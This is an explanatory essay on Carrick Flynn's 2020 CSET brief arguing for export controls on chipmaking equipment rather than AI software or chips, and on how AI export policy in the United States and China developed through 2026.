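# Carrick Flynn's 2020 Case for Export Controls on AI Hardware Rather Than AI Software

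## What the report recommended

Carrick Flynn's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* is a short policy brief about which parts of AI the United States should restrict from export. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published it in February 2020. Flynn considered software, algorithms, data, chips, and the machines used to make chips, and concluded that the machines were by far the best target for controls. He recommended strict controls on them, no new controls on general AI software, and no broad controls on AI chips until the controls on the machines were in place. Readers often shorten this to "control hardware, not software", which is wrong about the chips and partly wrong about the software.

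### Export controls and the question Commerce asked

An export control is a legal rule against sending goods, software or technical information to certain countries or users without a government licence. If an engineer in California shows controlled technical data to a colleague who is not a US national, that can also count as an export. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", and it is one reason AI researchers worry about controls on their work.

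Several American agencies control exports. The State Department licenses weapons, while the Commerce Department licenses "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles this licensing and keeps the Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use items whose export may need a licence.

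Some export controls apply to the item itself, so a given machine needs a licence for export to a given country no matter who buys it. End-use and end-user controls depend instead on the purpose or the buyer, so the same chip might need a licence if the customer is a missile laboratory but not if it is a phone maker. In both cases, officials may grant nearly every application or refuse nearly every one. A country can therefore tighten its policy a great deal by refusing more applications, without adding items to the control list.

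The modern American system dates from 1940, and Congress gave it a lasting peacetime form in 1949. The main statute for dual-use goods lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the controls in force under emergency powers until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date. One section of the Act required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and to control their export. With some exceptions, that section, as now codified in the United States Code, obliges Commerce to at least require a licence to export such a technology to any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. Fergusson and colleagues count China among those countries. So if the government had declared some branch of AI an emerging technology, a licence requirement for China would have followed almost automatically.

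On 19 November 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public how it should choose which emerging technologies to control. Its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) listed 14 broad categories for consideration. The second was AI and machine learning, with eleven examples that included neural networks, computer vision, machine translation, "AI cloud technologies" and "AI chipsets". BIS said it did not want to extend its controls further into "fundamental research". It also repeated the three things the Act required it to weigh: how far other countries had developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread.

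Chipmaking equipment was not among the 14 categories. The Commerce Control List already covered some of it, and the Bureau did not intend to reopen existing entries. Commerce had therefore not asked about the part of the supply chain that Flynn would most want to control.

*National Security Commission on AI Recommends Export Controls on Semiconductor Hardware* (Abdelhady, 2020), a legal analysis from January 2020, reported that many commenters had found the categories too broad or the technologies too immature to control. BIS had not yet issued rules to match its notice. It had made one narrow rule, on 6 January 2020, restricting exports of AI software that automates the analysis of geospatial imagery. It was still an open question whether BIS would go further with AI when Flynn's brief appeared.

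### From a comment letter to a brief

CSET, one of the bodies that responded to the Bureau, was brand new. Georgetown University announced its founding grant of $55 million from the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, in *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*. Open Philanthropy dates the award to January 2019 and lists it under potential risks from advanced AI. The centre's founding director, Jason Matheny, had previously run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community.

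CSET's comment letter, which Matheny (2019) signed on 10 January, already contained most of Flynn's later argument. Matheny told the Commerce Department that AI software was unlikely to be an effective point of control, that controlling AI chips was "not currently desirable", and that controlling the equipment for making them probably was. He and Flynn used the same market shares to show how few countries make the equipment. Both also cited the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer whose builders turned to Chinese processors after the United States stopped Intel from supplying its processors.

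Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. In its *Interim Report*, published in November 2019, the commission wrote that the government "should continue to use" export controls to protect American and allied advantages in AI hardware, above all in chipmaking equipment. It insisted that allies act together, since controls by the United States alone would hurt American firms without measurably changing what adversaries could buy. For AI itself, the commission preferred closer scrutiny of end uses and end users to a list of controlled items, and it noted that any such control would be hard to apply to software.

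This is to some extent independent support for CSET's position, but the two bodies were in contact while both were forming their views. Matheny was one of the 15 commissioners, and the Commission thanked CSET's staff for their analysis of cooperation with allies.

In December 2019 CSET published a more technical paper, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, in which Khan (2019) identified photolithography, the step that prints circuit patterns on silicon with light, as the main choke point in China's supply of AI chips. A choke point is a stage with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls every later stage. Khan considered joint controls by the United States, the Netherlands and Japan on the more advanced photolithography machines. He noted that the machines were already on the control lists but that officials often granted export licences, and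 he suggested that a new regime could deny them by default. He made no firm recommendation because such controls would have "complex positive and negative effects", which he left for later work to weigh.

In 2019, the Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block sales to China of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced photolithography equipment, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS. By the time Flynn's brief came out, the idea of controlling chipmaking equipment for the sake of AI was more than a year old at CSET, had the backing of a national commission, and had been put into practice for the most important machine.

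Flynn was a research fellow at CSET with a law degree from Yale, and had earlier been founding assistant director of the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, according to the CSET staff biography *Carrick Flynn*. An endnote dates the writing of the brief to 18 February 2020, but Flynn consulted one of the web pages in its bibliography in July 2019. Khan thanked Flynn in December, and Flynn thanked Khan and Matheny in February. The order of publication is therefore a poor guide to who thought of what first, and it makes more sense to treat the CSET texts as one body of work that several people developed together.

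Flynn changed the letter's position in two ways. Matheny had treated AI software as a single category that was a bad target for controls, with "rare" exceptions. Flynn divided it into a part that the government should leave alone and a part worth controlling, which he discussed under its own heading. Matheny had also warned that controls on chips would push other countries to make their own. Flynn kept this warning but added that chip controls could work if controls on chipmaking equipment came first.

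### The four verdicts

Some of Flynn's terms are dated. "AI" in the brief means artificial neural networks. "General-purpose AI software" means the free libraries, such as Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, that programmers use to build AI systems. Flynn compares them to a machine shop, where people make specialised tools. An "untrained algorithm" is a published method that can learn from data, and a "trained algorithm" is a system that has learned a task, which most people would now call a trained model.

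| Part of AI | Flynn's judgement | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose software, untrained algorithms and most data sets | New controls would probably fail, and would damage American AI | No new controls |
| Application-specific software, trained algorithms and militarily sensitive data | Useful targets, but existing rules already cover them | Keep to narrow end-use and end-user controls, extending them where necessary |
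| Chipmaking equipment | Probably a highly effective point of control | Strict controls, as a high priority |
| AI chips | Not yet a promising target for wider controls | For now, only targeted end-use and end-user controls |

The last two rows depend on each other. A country that cannot buy chips but can still buy the machines to make them has a strong incentive to produce its own (import substitution). Flynn therefore thinks that controlling chips before equipment would be self-defeating. This objection to chip controls is much weaker once the equipment is controlled.

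Much of this equipment was already on the control list, so "strict" controls would mostly mean changing how officials handled licence applications. Flynn observes that they usually granted licences for machines that make chips a generation or two behind the best. The brief sets no technical threshold for which machines should be off limits, and it does not discuss how Washington might persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to cooperate, which the Commission had called critical. Readers can find those details in Khan's work or in the paper that Khan and Flynn wrote together two months later.

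### Two common misreadings

In the second row of the brief's table, Flynn lists trained algorithms among the useful targets for export controls. He expects enforcement there to be easier than for general-purpose software, "though still difficult". It is a misreading to say that he dismissed controls on trained AI models as impractical. That word comes from CSET's 2019 letter, in which Matheny wrote that it was "impractical to list" the principles, algorithms, models, architectures, parameter weights and data sets that make up the non-hardware side of AI. Parameter weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Flynn did not repeat Matheny's sentence.

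Flynn's endorsement covered only narrow trained systems, each built for a single task such as surveillance or censorship. Extending it to a model that can write code, translate and plan would need further argument. This difference matters more now than it did in 2020. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the Biden administration placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time in January 2025. The government later rescinded that framework, but a subsequent letter required a licence to transfer Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. The case against measures of this kind comes from Matheny's letter rather than Flynn's brief.

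Flynn recommended export controls on chipmaking equipment but not yet on chips, a distinction that is lost when both are called "hardware." Flynn headed the section on chips with a warning that increased controls "at this time" would probably be counterproductive. This left open the possibility of increasing them later, and Flynn accepted that carefully targeted controls on particular users and uses of chips might be appropriate in the meantime.

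### Dependence as the aim

Flynn wanted to keep China's AI dependent on supply chains that run through democratic countries. If China could not import chipmaking equipment, it would have to keep buying AI chips from firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. The governments of those countries could then influence how China used the chips by blocking sales for uses that threatened security or human rights. Most sales would have to continue for this to work, because if the countries cut China off entirely, they would have nothing left to withhold and China would have a strong motive to find another source.

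The sequel, Khan and Flynn's *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), states the aim in its title. It recommended that the democracies keep exporting chips to China for peaceful commercial purposes, but not for use by its military or surveillance apparatus. CSET's later summary, *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints*, likewise recommended barring exports of the advanced equipment but restricting chips only for particular users and uses.

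The policy would let China keep its access to modern chips but remove its ability to make them. Khan and Flynn estimated that strict equipment controls would reduce Chinese firms' share of the world's chipmaking capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%. Weighted for how advanced the chips are, the share would fall from 3% to 0.2%, which they described as effectively ending China's hope of competing in advanced chips for the foreseeable future.

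The plan would also give the officials who license chips a demanding job. They would have to distinguish peaceful buyers from military ones and notice when a peaceful buyer passes chips to a military one. The Commission had warned that checking end uses and end users takes more resources than checking items against a list. Flynn relies on such checks for chips, trained algorithms and sensitive data, but does not say what they would cost or how well they had worked before.

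## Why the report rejected new controls on AI software

Flynn's argument about software depends on his distinction between general-purpose libraries such as PyTorch, which he compares to a machinist's shop, and the application-specific tools that programmers make with them, such as a system that picks out banned images in chat messages. The methods in these libraries are often decades old, and they do nothing until someone trains them on a large amount of data about a task. In Flynn's account, the resulting tool can do only that task.

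### The case for leaving the shop alone

Flynn thought that export controls on AI software libraries would fail because they would require companies to guard software that was already free online and that they wanted to give away. Even when companies sell expensive software and spend money on fighting piracy, people often pirate it anyway. Google and Facebook wanted as many people as possible to use their libraries, because outside developers improve the code for free, new employees arrive already knowing it, and the company can sell related products. Google, for example, sells access to chips designed to work with TensorFlow.

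Flynn also thought controls would do harm in the United States. American developers share and improve these libraries over the internet, so a rule that kept foreigners out would also cut Americans off from one another. He compared this to American researchers mailing encyclopedias to each other while everyone else has Wikipedia. He expected the cost of compliance to fall hardest on small firms and start-ups. Lower profits would also mean less money for research, at a time when the Chinese government planned to spend billions subsidizing its own AI industry.

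The "deemed export" rule made this worse, because it meant a control on AI software could shut foreign researchers out of projects inside American laboratories. More than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers were immigrants, and Flynn expected some of the best researchers to leave or never come. This is his strongest argument about harm, because it follows from how the law already worked.

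Flynn's argument about relations between researchers and the government is less convincing. One of his examples is Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Another is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. Many researchers were angry even though OpenAI published the underlying software. Flynn illustrates their anger with a Reddit post asking whether its author should withhold a model trained on MNIST, a beginner's data set of handwritten digits. These examples show that AI researchers had strong views about secrecy and war, but they are weak evidence of how researchers would have reacted to an export rule. The quarrel over Maven was about working for the military, and OpenAI withheld GPT-2 voluntarily.

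CSET's 2019 letter had raised a further problem, that "AI" has no precise definition. Matheny expected that a vague rule would lead conscientious researchers to share less than the law allowed, while "the brazen" would exploit the ambiguity to avoid complying, so the burden would fall mostly on the people who posed the least risk.

### Narrow products and a narrow rule

Flynn thought application-specific software was easier to control because its sellers also want to limit copying. They spend heavily to develop the product and profit by selling it. His example was Palantir, a data-analysis company that charged many thousands of dollars per user, though he conceded it was not mainly an AI company.

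Flynn also thought that existing law covered AI built for surveillance or censorship. The Commerce Control List includes software "specially designed" for developing, producing or using controlled goods, including equipment for crime control and detection, and he read this as broad enough to apply to such AI. He suggested that these controls might please AI researchers, whom he described as largely civil libertarians. He based this on limited evidence, a study of technology entrepreneurs' political views and a conversation with a researcher at OpenAI.

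Six weeks before Flynn finished his brief, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a narrow control of this kind, *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), which he does not mention. Geospatial imagery means pictures of the Earth's surface, such as those from satellites. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021), the rule applied to software specially designed for training a "deep convolutional neural network", a type of network suited to images, to analyse such pictures automatically. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. The Bureau justified the rule by saying the software might give the United States a military or intelligence advantage.

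The control was temporary. Hogan Lovells' *US imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) explains that the software would drop to the lowest level of control after a year unless the government extended the measure or gave the software a permanent listing. The government could extend the measure only if it had also proposed that other countries adopt the control. It later extended the measure to January 2022.

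The phrase "specially designed" kept the rule narrow. A programmer can use PyTorch to train a network on satellite pictures, but nobody designed PyTorch for that purpose, so the rule did not restrict it. The rule therefore avoided nearly all the harms on Flynn's list. But a competent team abroad could still build its own version of the controlled software from freely available parts. A control like this can deny foreign buyers a finished product, and perhaps delay them, but it can do little to stop them from making their own.

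### When one file is both shop and tool

Flynn wrote that each specialised tool "can only serve a single, narrow purpose". This was already doubtful in February 2020, and his own bibliography includes OpenAI's GPT-2 paper, *Language models are unsupervised multitask learners*. Today a single file of weights can translate, write code and search software for security flaws, which makes it as general as the machinist's shop. It is also very expensive to produce, and a company that sells access to it has as much reason to guard it as Palantir has to guard its software.

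In 2020, AI libraries were general-purpose and free, while AI products had narrow uses and owners who wanted to protect them. Flynn therefore did not have to decide whether controls should depend on how general software is or on whether its owner wants to protect it. The weights of closed models are general-purpose, and their owners want to protect them. That makes them a good target for controls if the owner's incentives matter most. But the legal tools Flynn relied on fit them badly, because nobody "specially designed" a general model for surveillance or any other particular use. Flynn expected natural extensions of the existing approach to meet all "existing and foreseeable" needs for controls in this area, which now looks wrong for general models.

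Open-weight models are like the libraries in that their makers want them to spread. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* defines them as models whose weights people are free to download, use and modify. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, China cannot accumulate hardware as the United States can, so it compensates by releasing models and letting developers around the world improve them. This offsets some of the effect of American controls on chips. If that is right, hardware controls have given Chinese companies another reason to give their software away.

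### What governments have tried

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025, an American framework that mostly concerned chips, also controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. It did not cover smaller closed models or any open-weight models, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. According to Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New US Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), the rule also applied to weights that companies abroad had trained on American chips, and officials exempted open models because they judged the economic and social benefits to be greater than the threat.

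The control on weights was never really tested. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the whole rule because the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). A year later the law firm Mayer Brown described the government's position as a policy of not enforcing the rule.

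Still, the rule did address one of Matheny's objections. He had called it impractical to list the parts of AI, such as parameter weights. The drafters avoided this problem by setting a threshold of 10^26 training operations, and a developer can usually tell whether a training run has passed it. But the threshold measures the computing used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

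The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic of 12 June 2026 named two models, Mythos and Fable, instead of setting a threshold. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that another American company had warned officials of a way around the models' safeguards. The workaround would have exposed the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find.

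The letter applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos. Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

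One of the letter's two legal grounds was a rule about military-intelligence uses and users in countries such as China and Russia. This is an end-use and end-user control, the kind Flynn wanted to extend. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person. The overreach is not surprising, because a model that can do almost anything has no particular end use, and when its maker cannot tell users apart, a control aimed at a few of them can easily end up applying to everyone.

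In Announcement No. 48, published on 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, AI agents and computing clusters. The restriction on models would start at 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Models that companies have already published would be exempt, and companies that publish models in future would get a licence automatically.

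A ministry spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua that installing a restricted model locally in another country would count as an export, but selling access to it over the internet would not (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). The spokesperson said an automatic licence would be available for lower-risk exports, such as installing the model on the company's own cloud servers abroad. The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code, but only restrict the export of AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities.

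Most of this is not yet law. The comment period ended on 15 November, and there was no public sign of a final list by early December. But since the day of the announcement, companies have had to register with the ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies, even for deals already under way. They must also register if the technology's owner is coming under foreign ownership. They must state on the form who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose and at what price.

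Officials had considered going further. They consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign users' downloads of model weights, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. The October draft is much milder, but it still requires a licence, which is granted automatically. The ministry would probably find it easier to stop granting these licences later than to build a new system.

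### Which objections carry over to model weights

Flynn's view that controls cannot stop software from spreading still holds for open weights. Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, and no licence rule can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Khawam nevertheless thinks that export controls can still work at the right choke points.

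Controls are more practical for closed weights. The developer keeps the file on servers it controls and would lose a lot of money if it leaked. A regulator has only a few companies to supervise and can attach conditions to any transfer. Flynn's argument about piracy, which counted against controls on libraries, supports them here. But if someone published a comparable open model a few months later, the controls would have delayed access only until then.

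Developers can also copy part of a closed model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, they train a new model on the existing model's answers. Controls on transferring the weights do not prevent this, and the legal basis for controlling access is uncertain. Mayer Brown points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS the power to control remote access, suggesting that BIS does not have it yet. China's draft does not cover remote access, so it too would do little about distillation.

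Later events have best supported the worry about foreign researchers. For two weeks in June 2026, Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully use the company's best models without a licence. Americans also lost access, even though the letter requiring licences did not apply to them. This resembled the excessive caution that Matheny had predicted, but the cause was different. The letter was clear enough about who needed a licence, but Anthropic had no quick way to check who did.

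A high threshold now spares the start-ups Flynn had in mind from compliance costs, provided they train only small models. But controls on large models can still affect the small firms that buy access to them. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the June letter, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers.

It is unclear whether controls on weights would sour relations as Flynn feared. Anthropic objected strongly to the June letter, but said in the same statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Anthropic is only one company, though, and because it sells closed models, it may feel differently from researchers who want to publish theirs.

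Another objection, which neither Flynn nor Matheny raised, is that publishing a model might be speech protected by the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights qualify, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. The closest precedent is *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to export rules on encryption software, in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

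Weights are a harder case than source code, because programmers write code partly for other people to read, whereas nobody writes weights by hand or learns much by reading them. But researchers publish weights to share their work, and American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. The objection is therefore stronger against requiring a licence to publish weights than against requiring one to transfer a closed file to a customer. The diffusion rule avoided most of this problem by exempting open weights, but this left anyone abroad free to download the best open models.

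## Why it put chipmaking equipment before chips

Training and running AI systems takes a great deal of computing power, which AI chips supply. Anyone can copy software for almost nothing, but chips must be made in factories, with machines that very few companies can build. A factory makes a chip by sending a thin disc of silicon (a wafer) through hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines. IAPS puts the machines at 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new factory. A country that can neither buy nor build these machines cannot make advanced chips, however good its designs are.

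Older chips are a poor substitute for advanced ones. Khan estimated that training a leading AI system on less advanced chips could cost orders of magnitude more. The industry names each generation of manufacturing, or node, in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean more transistors on a chip. AI chips were typically at 16 nm or below when Khan wrote, and he expected that without foreign equipment Chinese factories would eventually be limited to 90 nm at best.

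### Few makers, in allied countries

According to the 2016 US government report Flynn used, American firms had 47% of the world market for chipmaking equipment, Japanese firms 30%, Dutch firms 17%, and South Korean and German firms less than 3% each. He thought the machines were fairly easy to define, monitor and track. His main example was photolithography, where one Dutch firm, ASML, sold a few dozen machines a year at $116 million each and still had a long backlog. That description fits ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Equipment so large, rare and expensive is hard to smuggle or steal.

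The equipment is also hard to copy, because it is the product of decades of production experience and billions of dollars of research. Khan thought China mainly lacked the know-how that engineers pick up on the job, more than money, blueprints or machines to take apart. ASML depends on a single German supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT, for its lenses and mirrors. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, quotes ASML's admission that it effectively could not do business without Zeiss.

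The plan needs allies, as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had said. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands together hold 94% of the chipmaking equipment market, but if the United States acts alone, foreign firms with about half the market can keep selling to China.

Total market share doesn't reliably show which countries can stop production, though. A factory with no lithography machines cannot make up for it with extra etching machines. The Netherlands has only 17% of the market, but it can keep China from using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography because nobody else makes the machines. The United States has 47%, but it has much less power to block production where a Japanese firm sells a competing tool. Khan and Flynn listed six other types of equipment as possible targets for control, and said that both Japan and the United States would have to take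 part for all six.

The 47% also overstates what American law could reach. American toolmakers have factories in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, and for years they could often ship machines from there to China without an American licence. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a late-2024 study by Gregory Allen at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared the three largest American toolmakers' equipment sales in China with all exports of such equipment from American soil to China. The sales were 1.1 times the exports in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024. In 2024 the American government brought some of the machines made abroad under its controls with a foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with American technology.

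### Why the order matters

If the United States banned exports of AI chips to China but kept selling it the machines that make them, Chinese companies that used to buy American chips would have to buy at home. Chinese chipmakers would gain the customers and revenue that American firms lost, and they could spend the money on American, Dutch and Japanese equipment. If they learned to make chips that could replace the American ones, the ban would no longer limit China's supply.

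If the United States instead bans exports of chipmaking equipment but keeps selling chips, Chinese chipmakers have to compete with better foreign products and cannot buy the equipment to catch up. China then stays dependent on foreign chips, as Flynn wanted.

The same reasoning also counts against equipment controls, since a ban on foreign machines gives Chinese toolmakers more customers. Flynn answers that the machines are much harder to make than the chips. His argument for controlling equipment first works if China could learn to make good chips on imported machines fairly quickly but would need far longer to make the machines. Khan's preliminary estimate was that making the machines would take China at least a decade.

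The argument also assumes that how hard China tries to make its own chips depends a good deal on what foreigners will sell it. Khan and Flynn reported that the Chinese government already planned to spend $150 billion on its chip industry over ten years. If the government wanted self-sufficiency anyway, a ban on chips would add less to its motivation than Flynn supposed, though it would still send customers to Chinese chipmakers.

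### The TaihuLight case

Flynn gives one historical case of a chip ban backfiring, the TaihuLight supercomputer, which CSET's letter had also cited. He writes that the United States blocked Intel's Xeon processors in 2016 and that China replaced them with the SW26010. Less than a year and a half later, the TaihuLight was the fastest computer in the world, and it remained so for two years. The Chinese processor industry gained experience and hundreds of millions of dollars, at Intel's expense.

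The dates do not fit, because Flynn's source for Intel's losses is from April 2015 and his source for the TaihuLight's ranking is from June 2016, 14 months later. The "2016" is probably a mistake for 2015.

A bigger problem is that the 2015 licence refusal blocked Intel chips for an upgrade to Tianhe-2, a supercomputer in Guangzhou, while the TaihuLight was a separate project in Wuxi. The TaihuLight's builders could hardly have designed a processor and assembled the world's fastest computer around it in 14 months, so they had almost certainly chosen the Chinese chip before the ban. Tianhe-2 would have been the better example, because its builders later replaced Intel's accelerators with Chinese ones.

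Flynn says in an endnote that it is also unclear who manufactured the SW26010, though at least one source names SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker. SMIC imported much of its equipment from the United States, and until 2016 a programme let it receive American machines without the normal licence review. If SMIC made the chips on those machines, then American equipment helped China get round an American chip ban, which is what Flynn was warning about, but he could not establish that it did. The case is good evidence that Chinese engineers could design a fast processor, but it only weakly supports controlling chipmaking equipment before chips.

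### Had equipment controls spurred substitution?

Flynn wrote that the existing controls on chipmaking equipment had not led China to replace many foreign machines with its own, probably because they were so difficult and expensive to make. But officials usually granted licences for older machines, and a chipmaker that can get a licence has little reason to buy a worse Chinese machine. The lack of substitution under lenient controls is therefore very weak evidence of how China would respond to strict ones.

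Yangtze Memory, a leading Chinese maker of memory chips, was already preparing for American controls it feared. Allen's CSIS study cites press reports that the company began removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019, before any significant American control applied to it. The effort occupied more than 800 people full time at the company and its suppliers.

Khan and Flynn gave a more useful case in an endnote. In 2018 the United States imposed strict controls on Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker that was installing equipment in a new $6 billion factory. American and Dutch suppliers immediately withdrew their support staff, and the company halted operations. This is good evidence that a sudden cut-off can stop a single factory, but it doesn't show what a whole country would do with ten years' notice.

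### What the Brookings model assumed

In their April 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, Khan and Flynn proposed denying China all photolithography machines able to make chips at 45 nm and below. That covers extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines and the better deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, known as immersion machines, which shine light through a film of water to print finer patterns. Only ASML and Japan's Nikon made immersion machines.

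Khan and Flynn estimated the fall in Chinese firms' share of world capacity, from 15.2% to 10.6%, more by subtraction than by forecasting. They took an industry list of chip factories, removed the Chinese-owned capacity at 45 nm and below, and assumed that factories elsewhere would take up the work. For the quality-adjusted share, they counted transistors instead of wafers, which gave advanced factories more weight. That share almost disappeared because the capacity they removed, though less than a third of the Chinese total, accounted for more than nine-tenths of it.

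The result depends on strong assumptions. Khan and Flynn treated every factory as if it made only the most advanced chips it supported, including chips it only planned to make. They also assumed that Chinese firms could not maintain their machines in the long run without foreign help, so the capacity would disappear as the machines wore out. They gave no date for this and did not model Chinese firms learning to make replacements.

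The effect of the controls also depends on whether they cover foreign-owned factories in China. Companies such as TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix own advanced factories there. If the controls exempted these, the quality-adjusted share of all factories located in China would fall from 6.1% to 3.3%, instead of almost to zero. Khan and Flynn called this a difficult choice and suggested supplying the existing foreign-owned factories but refusing them equipment for upgrades.

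No government has tried the policy in this form. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan tightened their export rules from 2022, but China could still buy many DUV machines, so the results since then are evidence about a weaker policy.

### Chinese chipmaking since 2020

In September 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor that SMIC had made without EUV. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, SMIC used DUV machines and multi-patterning, in which the factory splits a pattern too fine for the machine into several coarser ones and prints them one after another. TSMC had made its own early 7 nm chips this way.

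Khan and Flynn wrote in 2020 that immersion DUV machines could make chips down to 7 nm, and that the Dutch ban on EUV would stop China from going further. The 7 nm chip that SMIC made for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro fits that account, although many people took the phone as proof that the controls had failed. The chip strengthens Khan and Flynn's case for controlling DUV machines as well as EUV.

China meanwhile bought more equipment than ever. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained figures from the five leading toolmakers, which have 80–85% of the market. Their sales to China reached $38 billion in 2024, up 66% from 2022, and made up 39% of their revenue. That year ASML sold most of its immersion DUV machines to China. Allen attributes much of the surge to stockpiling by Chinese firms that expected tighter rules. Toolmakers' executives said customers were struggling to absorb what they had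 bought.

A drop in purchases would support that explanation, but purchases had barely fallen by the end of 2025. SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association, put equipment spending in China at $49.3 billion that year, 0.5% less than in 2024. Its measure is broader than the committee's, so the two are not directly comparable. China's share of world spending still fell from about 42% to 37%, because Taiwan's spending rose by 90% in the rush to make AI chips.

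Flynn was probably right that the machines are hard to smuggle. The *Where the Chips Fall* guide describes smuggling of AI chips in orders worth over $100 million, while the best-documented ways around the equipment controls involve ordinary purchases. Huawei, for example, obtained DUV machines through a network of affiliated companies, according to IAPS. SMIC had a restricted advanced factory and an unrestricted older one, joined by a bridge with an automated track that carried wafers between them. A machine sold lawfully to the older factory could work on advanced chips, so knowing its location would not have helped much.

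Even so, China makes few AI chips. IAPS expects China's total output in 2026, including Huawei's, to be only 1–2% of what American companies produce. Limited access to chipmaking equipment is not the only cause. In 2024, Huawei's best AI processors still relied on high-bandwidth memory from Samsung, and the United States restricted sales of that memory the same year.

China's toolmakers have grown from a very small base. According to the Select Committee, their share of the Chinese market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, and their share of the world market rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. Allen puts their 2023 share of the Chinese market lower, at 9.6%. Most of the growth has been outside lithography. A 2015 government roadmap called for Chinese immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030, but the committee found that China had not produced a commercially viable machine of either kind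 as of October 2025. Huawei has been working on such machines and applied for a patent on EUV lithography in 2022.

### Have the controls helped Chinese toolmakers?

In November 2024, Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich argued in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that American controls had "turbocharged" China's efforts to do without American equipment. Chinese chipmakers no longer trusted American suppliers, so they were redesigning their production lines around machines from China or third countries. American toolmakers would lose revenue and have less money for research. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, which sell chipmaking equipment, paid for the study. That is a reason to read it with some care, although these companies also know better than most who is taking their customers.

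Allen, whose study RAND funded, thinks this gets the timing wrong. China set its targets for replacing foreign equipment in 2015, three years before the American action against the telecoms firm ZTE that alarmed Chinese leaders. Chinese toolmakers' research spending grew very fast before and after the controls, and its growth has slowed somewhat since 2021. He accepts that the controls made China want its own equipment more, but points out that they also cut its toolmakers off from foreign parts and expertise. China came to dominate the machinery for making solar cells without any pressure from American export controls.

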